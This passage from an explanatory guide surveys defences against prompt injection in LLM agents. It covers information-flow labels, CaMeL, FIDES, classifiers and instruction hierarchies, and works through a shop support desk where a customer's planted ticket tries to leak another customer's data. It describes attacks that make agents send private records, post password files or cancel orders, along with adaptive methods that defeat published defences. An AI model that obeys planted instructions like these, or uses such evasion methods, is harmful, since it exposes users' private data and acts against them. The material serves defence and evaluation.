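Closing the exits still leaves the reply open, because the support assistant has to answer customers, and it doesn't stop Max's text from triggering actions inside the shop's own systems. Several designs address both problems by assuming that planted text will sometimes fool the model. They use ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from and decide whether an action may go ahead. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a rule of thumb that fits this approach: an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do for its user.

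### How labels combine

An information-flow label has an integrity part, which records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a reader part, which lists who may see it. The software labels data as it arrives and stores the label separately from the text, so nothing Max writes can change the label. The method is much older than LLMs. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects it to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

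Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels combine when a result draws on several inputs:

- The result is untrusted if any input is untrusted.
- Its permitted readers are the people who may read every input, which is the intersection of the reader lists.

The software can't see which parts of the context a model used, so it assumes that the model used all of them. Sara's request counts as trusted and contains nothing secret. The other labels at the support desk are:

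| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Max's ticket | Untrusted | Sara, Max |
| Ben's record | Untrusted, because Ben typed parts of it | Sara, Ben |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Sara |
| Draft based only on Max's ticket and Max's own record | Untrusted | Sara, Max |

The third row follows from {Sara, Max} ∩ {Sara, Ben} = {Sara}. If the assistant puts that summary in a reply to Max, the software blocks the reply because Max isn't a permitted reader, regardless of how Max's ticket is worded. It would block the reply even if the summary contained nothing about Ben.

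The same check also catches accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without Alex's approval.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies that software can enforce with these labels. The confidentiality policy allows data to go only to its permitted readers. Max's text could still make the assistant cancel Ben's order, since that sends nothing to the wrong person. The second policy allows actions with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take them, so it would block the cancellation. If software enforced only this second policy, Sara could deliberately send Ben's address to a courier,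 but Max's ticket could not trigger the same release.

A simple agent can do very little under the second policy. As soon as it reads one ticket, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can't reply to anyone. To be useful, an agent has to make its decisions without reading the tickets.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If Sara asks for a summary of the latest ticket, which is Max's, the steps are:

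1. The controller gives Sara's request to the privileged model, which asks for the ticket.
2. The controller fetches the ticket, stores it under the name VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller has the quarantined model write one and stores it as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Sara.

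Max's text can distort the summary, but it can't start a lookup or a reply. Willison allowed one exception to the separation. The quarantined model may choose from a fixed set of categories, and the controller may pass the choice on after checking that it is in the set.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the design. The quarantined model can still write something that persuades a user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

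In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

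### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, closes this gap with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the request about Bob:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model pick out the document's name and Bob's address, and sends the document.
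2. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and values computed from others inherit their tags.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.
4. The address came from the notes, so the policy treats it as untrusted. Unless it is an address the user already trusts, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

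This design suits the support desk because the assistant does the same work for every ticket. From Sara's request alone, the privileged model can write a loop that takes each late-delivery ticket, fetches the record of the account that filed it, has the quarantined model draft an answer from the ticket and the record, and sends the answer to that account. When the loop reaches Max's ticket, the quarantined model receives only Max's data. His text can spoil his own answer, but it can't add a step that opens Ben's record.

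The shop would still have to write a policy for each tool. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing and maintaining policies is a burden and that frequent approval requests tire users. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI, but worries about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same ideas to an agent that chooses each step as it goes. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the context. It replaces a part with a variable name only if adding that part would make the context less trusted or more secret, so the planning model can read everything else.

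Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planning model has to know whether a request exists before it can choose the next step. FIDES handles this as follows:

1. The software fetches the emails and hides their text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request. The software forces the answer to be yes or no.
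3. The planning model looks at the answer. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a single yes or no, and a policy can allow the agent to act on it.
4. If the answer is yes, a second question extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it.

An attacker can therefore make the agent create an unwanted event but can't give it a new instruction, because a single bit is too small to contain one.

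Policies can also treat the parts of a tool call differently. A policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but allow untrusted text in the body. The support desk needs a policy like this because every useful reply draws on a customer's ticket.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that researchers most often use to compare these designs. It simulates an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or finding a hotel. Each task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. The version now in use has more than 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection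 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Fixed code checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts, because a model acting as judge might itself follow instructions in the planted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and one strong, fixed attack. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, which reads everything, and with an agent that hides untrusted text in variables and can never read their contents. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged not to be real successes.

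| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, with policies | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

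The basic agent and FIDES needed the policies to stop every attack. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because its planning model could read the contents of variables and act on them. The variables-only agent stopped every attack even without policies, because its planning model never reads untrusted text.

When both agents had to follow the policies, FIDES completed an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four environments and the basic agent completed 42 per cent, which is the 8 per cent improvement the paper reports. Without the policies, the basic agent completed 84 per cent, so an operator adding protection for the first time would notice a drop of 34 points.

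A better model recovers part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES led the basic agent by 16 points with the policies on and trailed it by only 6.3 points with them off. The remaining failures include tasks that FIDES is meant to block, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes. About 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks require steps that depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

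Two features of the test favour FIDES. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly, which a real operator can't arrange. AgentDojo also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, which the researchers removed after inspection. Across all the agents, they excluded cases where the benchmark had counted a call that the software had blocked, where the policy allowed the action, or where the attack had changed only some text. FIDES's score of zero successful attacks therefore means only that no attack broke the policies, and attackers may still have influenced the agent in other ways.

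*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". In tests by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), reported in *AttriGuard*, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed about 20 per cent fewer tasks and used about five times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

He and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which reruns each decision with the instructions in outside text toned down and blocks any tool call that does not reappear. It also stopped every fixed attack, while losing only about 3 per cent of tasks and using about twice the tokens. But it offers no guarantee. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting the text succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5. An operator has to decide whether a small, uncertain risk is worth accepting to complete more tasks.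 Even a success rate of a few per cent is high for a public web form, because Max can try as often as he likes.

AgentDojo may also understate how much these designs reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, plans that must change partway through, and third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. Such tasks would be especially hard for an agent that commits to a plan before reading anything.

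### Narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe. They advise builders to give up some generality so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns for doing this, two of which are the two-model design and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. The table shows how the shop could use the other four.

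| Pattern | Use at the shop | What Max can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A customer's question leads to "show my last order" or "open password settings" | Which listed action runs for him |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Read today's tickets, then email a digest to the manager | The content of the digest |
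| Map-reduce: a separate call reads each document and returns a checked value | Each ticket gets one of five labels | The label on his own ticket |
| Context minimisation: the software drops the request once the model has turned it into a query | The model writes an answer from the query's result, without the customer's wording | Which query runs |

The steps in the support-desk loop described above never change, so the shop could hard-code them instead of having a model write the loop. That would be cheaper than CaMeL and easier to check. A general office assistant can't do this, because nobody knows in advance what its user will ask.

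The paper also describes each pattern's weak points. If an email assistant commits to a plan before answering an attacker's message, the planted text can't add a step, but it can still influence who receives the email and what it says. For example, it can make the model look for extra private information and hide it in the reply. In the two-model pattern, the quarantined model can leak any private data it receives along with the attacker's text. It can also write instructions aimed at a colleague's assistant. Both risks are smaller if the quarantined model receives only one person's data at a time, as in the support-desk loop.

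Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply because it needs no labels. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with outsiders. An agent may have at most two in one session unless its actions are subject to human approval or another reliable check. This extends Willison's lethal trifecta to actions that do harm without leaking anything, such as cancelling an order.

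Under the rule, Sara could approve each reply, or the assistant could handle tickets without access to customer records. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule applies regardless of whose private data the agent can reach. An assistant that reads Max's ticket and record and replies to Max has all three properties, so the rule requires supervision even though nobody else's data is at risk. Reader labels would allow that reply. The rule is therefore better as a quick test of a design than as a substitute for tracking data. Meta adds that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answers, and that an approval step fails if the user confirms without looking.

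### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL protects one agent, but many systems have a main agent that gives tasks to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In its example, the main agent had to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. It got the applicants' data from a database agent, which had read a planted instruction along with the data. Neither agent's planning model saw the instruction. The main agent then put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction, and the agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

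Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The successful attack on the notification agent shows that a system can have a serious vulnerability even when its benchmark average is as low as 0.2 per cent. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest of the five models tested.

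The shop's assistant has the same weakness if it gives its summaries to a separate agent that writes replies. Each summary has to reach that agent as data, with its label attached.

CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, so its policies can't easily express a requirement about the whole job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that must resolve or escalate every open incident before it finishes. The system turns the planned program into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. This happens before any tool runs, so a bad plan wastes little money and changes nothing. The shop could use this method to require a staff member's approval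 before every refund. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Labels in released software

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how FIDES handles an attack like the GitHub ones described earlier. An agent sorts bug reports on a public repository, and one report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. If the model obeys, FIDES lets it read the file but marks the contents as private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

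By default, the software also hides untrusted results from the main model and processes them with a quarantined model. Microsoft recommends the feature for agents that read outside content and have powerful tools, but considers ordinary tool use enough when the worst outcome is a wrong answer. That standard is too lax for the support desk, where a wrong answer can close Ben's complaint.

GitHub's connector can now label its results too, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental option that enforces policies on the connector's tools. Microsoft says the option covers only some of those tools and doesn't yet support other connectors. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to connectors that lack them, and plans to propose a common format for the Model Context Protocol. Its announcements include no figures on how many attacks were stopped or how many tasks could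 no longer be completed in real use, so the benchmark results remain the main evidence.

The connector mistakenly marks everything in a private repository as trusted because of where it is stored. If an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private repository, the connector also marks the customer's instructions as trusted.

### What the guarantees leave open

If the labels and policies are right and the software has no bugs, untrusted text can't add a tool call to a plan that the agent made without reading that text, and data can't travel directly to someone its label excludes. This holds however persuasive the text is, but several other kinds of harm remain possible.

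The first is false content in an answer that the attacker may legitimately influence. Sara is allowed to read the summary of both tickets, so no policy stops Max's text from adding a false claim that Ben's parcel has arrived. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but the assistant could then never summarise a ticket. Summarising each ticket in its own call is more practical. Max's text could then corrupt only the part of the summary about his own ticket, and the software could show Sara which ticket each part came from.

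Information can also leak through the agent's choices. FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of the shop's data differ only in Ben's private details, and the assistant takes the same steps with both, then everything Max can see is the same. The guarantee doesn't apply when the steps differ, so the choice between two standard replies can still reveal something about Ben to Max. Timing and message length can also reveal information, and FIDES doesn't control them.

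Costa and colleagues argued in 2025 that blocking every leak through such choices would in effect forbid an agent to write anything an outsider can see once it has read anything private. They pointed out that web browsers and a tracking system for Android phones had also accepted these leaks as a compromise. Like the restricted channels described earlier, this compromise protects a whole mailbox better than a short secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an attacker can make such leaks efficient, and it offers a stronger guarantee that takes them into account.

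Wrong labels are probably the most common danger. Microsoft's framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets a label, the protection fails without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should be treated as untrusted instead. That would be safer, because a forgotten label would then block an action and somebody would notice.

An attacker can also influence an agent through data whose label is technically correct. In one of the FIDES tests, the agent had to change a user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It flagged a large payment as suspicious without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. No policy stopped it, because payment amounts counted as trusted even though the sender chooses the amount.

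Finally, a policy may permit too much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, planted text can still cause data to be sent in a plausible message, which is why CaMeL checks each call. Broad exceptions weaken that check. Approving every address at an email domain, or a web domain where anyone can open an account, is risky because an attacker may control one of the accounts.

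### How labels spread

Each time an agent reads something, its context can only become less trusted and readable by fewer people. After Sara's assistant has read tickets from 20 customers, only Sara may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to any of the customers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

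The simplest remedy is to start a new context for each customer. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, also keeps it out of the planning model's context, provided the model can complete the task without reading it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model pattern by letting helper agents use tools freely until they read untrusted data, after which the labels restrict them.

Other proposals loosen the labels. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that identifies which parts of the context influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those parts alone, and gives it only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much of each source an output carries. It also suggests that a verified signature on a document could justify fewer restrictions. But an estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can try to distort it. A signature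 proves who published a document but not that every sentence in it is harmless.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a compromise called FlowSeal. Ordinary software logs which records an agent has read. Before text goes out, a checker compares it with all of those records, looking for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies. At the support desk, this could allow a reply to Max that contains none of Ben's data, even though the assistant had read Ben's record. The checker works from a prompt, so it can make mistakes that a comparison of reader lists can't.

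Labels can also be too narrow. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) built a tool that tracks copied or reworded text, text that returns through memory in a later session, and influence on an agent's decisions. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it detected such flows substantially better than FIDES. It analyses an agent's activity afterwards, so it can't block a leak, but it can help an operator investigate one or find a missing label.

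### Other costs

| Cost | Advocates' reply | How far the reply holds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes fewer tasks | The loss shrinks as models improve, as it did for FIDES with o1 and for multi-CaMeL | Not for tasks in which the agent is supposed to follow an outsider's instructions |
| More model calls, with about five times the tokens for CaMeL in one test | The quarantined model can be small and cheap, or run on the user's own computer | The price falls, but the user still waits for the extra calls |
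| Somebody has to write and maintain policies | Connectors can supply policies, and software can derive simple ones from whether a tool only reads, reaches outside systems or deletes things | Good for a start, but a supplier doesn't know which of the shop's staff may see Ben's record |
| The restricted Python in CaMeL is hard to analyse | A purpose-built language could rule out more errors in advance | Models have seen far more Python, which is why CaMeL uses it |
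| Users have to approve blocked actions | The software asks only when a policy objects, and can show whose data would reach whom | Fewer and clearer requests should help, but a policy that objects too often trains people to click "yes" |

How many replies Sara has to approve depends on how well the labels fit the work. She will probably read a single unusual reply each week, but if every ticket triggers a request because the whole context has become untrusted, she may approve Max's reply without reading it.

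## What filters, model training and user approval add

Labels can't stop Max's ticket from putting a false line into a summary that Sara may read, and strict policies make more tasks fail than many companies will accept. Most products therefore also use defences that make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out. Some look for planted instructions, some train the model to ignore them, and others try to catch the resulting action.

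### Screening incoming text

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain planted instructions. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software withholds the text or stops the task. Developers usually make the classifier by training a small language model on ordinary text and known attacks. A classifier is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change.

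Choosing the threshold is harder because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 tickets a day and ten of them are attacks. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest tickets will flag about 109 tickets, about 100 of them honest. A higher threshold flags fewer honest tickets but misses more attacks.

Anthropic runs classifiers of this kind, which it calls prompt injection probes, on tool results before its Claude models act on them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the probes cut one automated attacker's success rate per attempt in coding tasks from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent. They made no difference when Claude operated a computer through its screen, where two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without them. Classifiers do worst on text that resembles ordinary business writing, like the email that got past Microsoft's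 classifier in EchoLeak.

### Marking untrusted passages

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, changes how untrusted text looks to the model. The software can put delimiters around a passage, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole passage. The system instructions explain the marking and tell the model to treat marked text only as data. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can include it in the text to make the passage appear to end early. Inserting a character between all the words makes the marking harder to fake, and encoding makes it harder still, but a weaker model may misread encoded text.

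The researchers reported that spotlighting cut attack success from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent in their experiments. Prompt sandwiching, a simpler method, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

Both methods add very little overhead, but they work only if the model follows the marks. In the web-request experiment by Lan and colleagues, tags around the page stopped none of 30 attacks on a small model.

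### Training models to rank and resist instructions

Developers can also train the model to give some instructions priority over others. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described an "instruction hierarchy" in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. Some training examples contain a conflict, such as a web page with an instruction to abandon the user's request, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given without that instruction. Other examples teach it to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, because a model that ignored all of those would be useless.

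The hierarchy helps with Max's ticket, which reaches the model as a tool result and so has the lowest rank. But Ben's ticket and record also have that rank. The hierarchy determines which instructions take priority, but has no rule about whose data may go to whom. If Sara has asked the assistant to answer every ticket, a reply to Max that includes Ben's address doesn't violate the hierarchy.

In adversarial training, developers add attacks to the training data. StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences of this type, teach a model to follow instructions only if they appear in the part of the prompt reserved for them. The Meta SecAlign paper reported that 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded.

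How well training protects a model depends heavily on where the training attacks come from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Models became meaningfully robust only when researchers searched for new attacks on them throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack included in that search. The search for image attacks could concentrate on small changes to the pixels, but a search for planted text has far more to cover because the text can be any passage in any language.

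### Checking what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the rerun defence that He and colleagues published in March 2026, tones down the ticket's instructions and checks whether the model still attempts the same lookup, rather than trying to recognise an attack by its wording. A legitimate lookup should remain because Sara's request is enough to explain it, but a planted one depends on the ticket's instructions and tends to disappear.

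A model's output varies from run to run, so a simple rerun would block many legitimate calls. To address this, AttriGuard gives the second run the same history of earlier actions, so that differences in history can't make the two runs diverge. It prepares several versions of the outside text, from lightly to heavily toned down, because heavy editing can remove facts the task needs. It also compares what the two calls would do, so small differences in wording don't count.

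He and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from AttriGuard's scope. One only changes the text of an answer, such as Max's false claim about Ben's parcel. The other works through a request that hands the decision to outside text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file", when an attacker can edit the file. They also regard attacks that change only the contents of a call as harder to stop than attacks that add a new call. The support desk is exposed to the harder kind, because the assistant was going to reply to Max anyway. AttriGuard would have to detect that one draft contains Ben's address and the other doesn't.

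Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time against AttriGuard and 29.5 to 82.0 per cent of the time against the other defences that had done well against fixed attacks. However, AttriGuard's inventors ran the test themselves, and the attacker was a program.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were for prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly for jailbreaks.

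The attacks all repeat the same loop: propose some texts, try them on the defended system, score the results, and use the scores to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. They need access to the model's internals, and the researchers found them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they score well.
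- Search keeps the best attacks of each round and has a language model write variations on them.
- People try to break the system by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate they reported for an automated attack.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
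|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
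| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 95% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The attack that beat sandwiching, which repeats the user's task, presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before that task. Against StruQ, successful texts often imitated system instructions. One text that passed the Protect AI classifier resembled a company policy on logging calendar changes, and a classifier strict enough to catch it would also flag many real policies.

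MELON is the closest of the 12 defences to AttriGuard. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as planted. The automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without details of how MELON worked. With those details, it found texts that told the agent to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising, and the rate rose to 95 per cent. AttriGuard held up much better against a similar automated search, but people have not yet attacked it in the same way. On the subset where Nasr and colleagues compared automated and human attacks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

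These conditions favoured the attacker, because the search had access to each classifier's confidence score and the researchers put no tight limit on computing power. Max would see neither the score nor the assistant's reasoning. But anyone can obtain several of these classifiers, so he could practise on his own copies, and the human participants succeeded with limited feedback. The rates come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't prove that it is the best classifier.

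Five of the paper's 14 authors had also worked on CaMeL, so they had some stake in the alternatives failing. But nine of the 14, including three of those five, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose products rely on trained models and classifiers. The attacks either work or they don't, and the researchers checked them by hand. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they block unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web were unsophisticated.

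### Current figures from Anthropic

Model developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is unusually detailed. It gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Claude's extended reasoning was on in all four tests in the table.

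| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

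The safeguards in the first three rows were the probes. The browsing test used auto mode, which adds a second classifier that checks each tool call before the agent makes it and blocks dangerous ones.

The results for the stronger coding attacker show why it matters whether a developer reports the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries succeeded in only two fewer scenarios.

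Anthropic fairly calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan, a security company, trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the user's exact task. But the earlier version of the attacker had less help than a real one might in another respect, because Gray Swan trained it against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browsing attacks likewise came from tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had designed them to beat auto mode. Even at face value, the browsing result of no successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7 per cent of scenarios.

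The model name on the card can also be misleading, because another model may have answered some of the requests. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when one of them flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, so nearly nine in ten attacks on it worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but those requests looked the least like hacking and may have been easier to resist. The combined figure is the relevant one for customers, since either model may answer their requests.

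### Comparing developers

The best comparison between companies is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The scenarios involve coding, using tools and operating a computer. The percentages below are the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the given number of attempts, as Anthropic reports them:

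| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, the lowest for a model from another company. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes, but with the classifiers that can hand a request to an older model. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so these low rates are subject to the same doubt as the original results of the 12 defences. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 per cent on the fixed set, but an attacker trained on the scenarios broke 38 out of 40.

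TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from OpenAI's card update of 3 August 2026. In direct attacks, a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI tested these with GPT-Red, an attacker model trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks. In the indirect tests, where the malicious instructions arrived through a tool, attacks succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the other two models in the family. Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate, so a company that asks a supplier for its "prompt injection rate" has to say which kind it means.

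OpenAI's 3.77 per cent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 9.26 or 0.07 per cent, because the companies used different attackers and tasks and because OpenAI's figures are averages over attempts. Those averages don't show in how many scenarios a persistent attacker would succeed. TechRepublic notes that they also don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

The figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. A builder should look up the results for the exact version in use and the kind of task it will do. Even a score of zero should be read with caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies to prompt injection tests.

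### How repeated attempts add up

If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
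| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% | 69 |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 19 |

Max can file 69 tickets in an afternoon. If the attempts were independent, a defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts would protect Ben poorly, because Max would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

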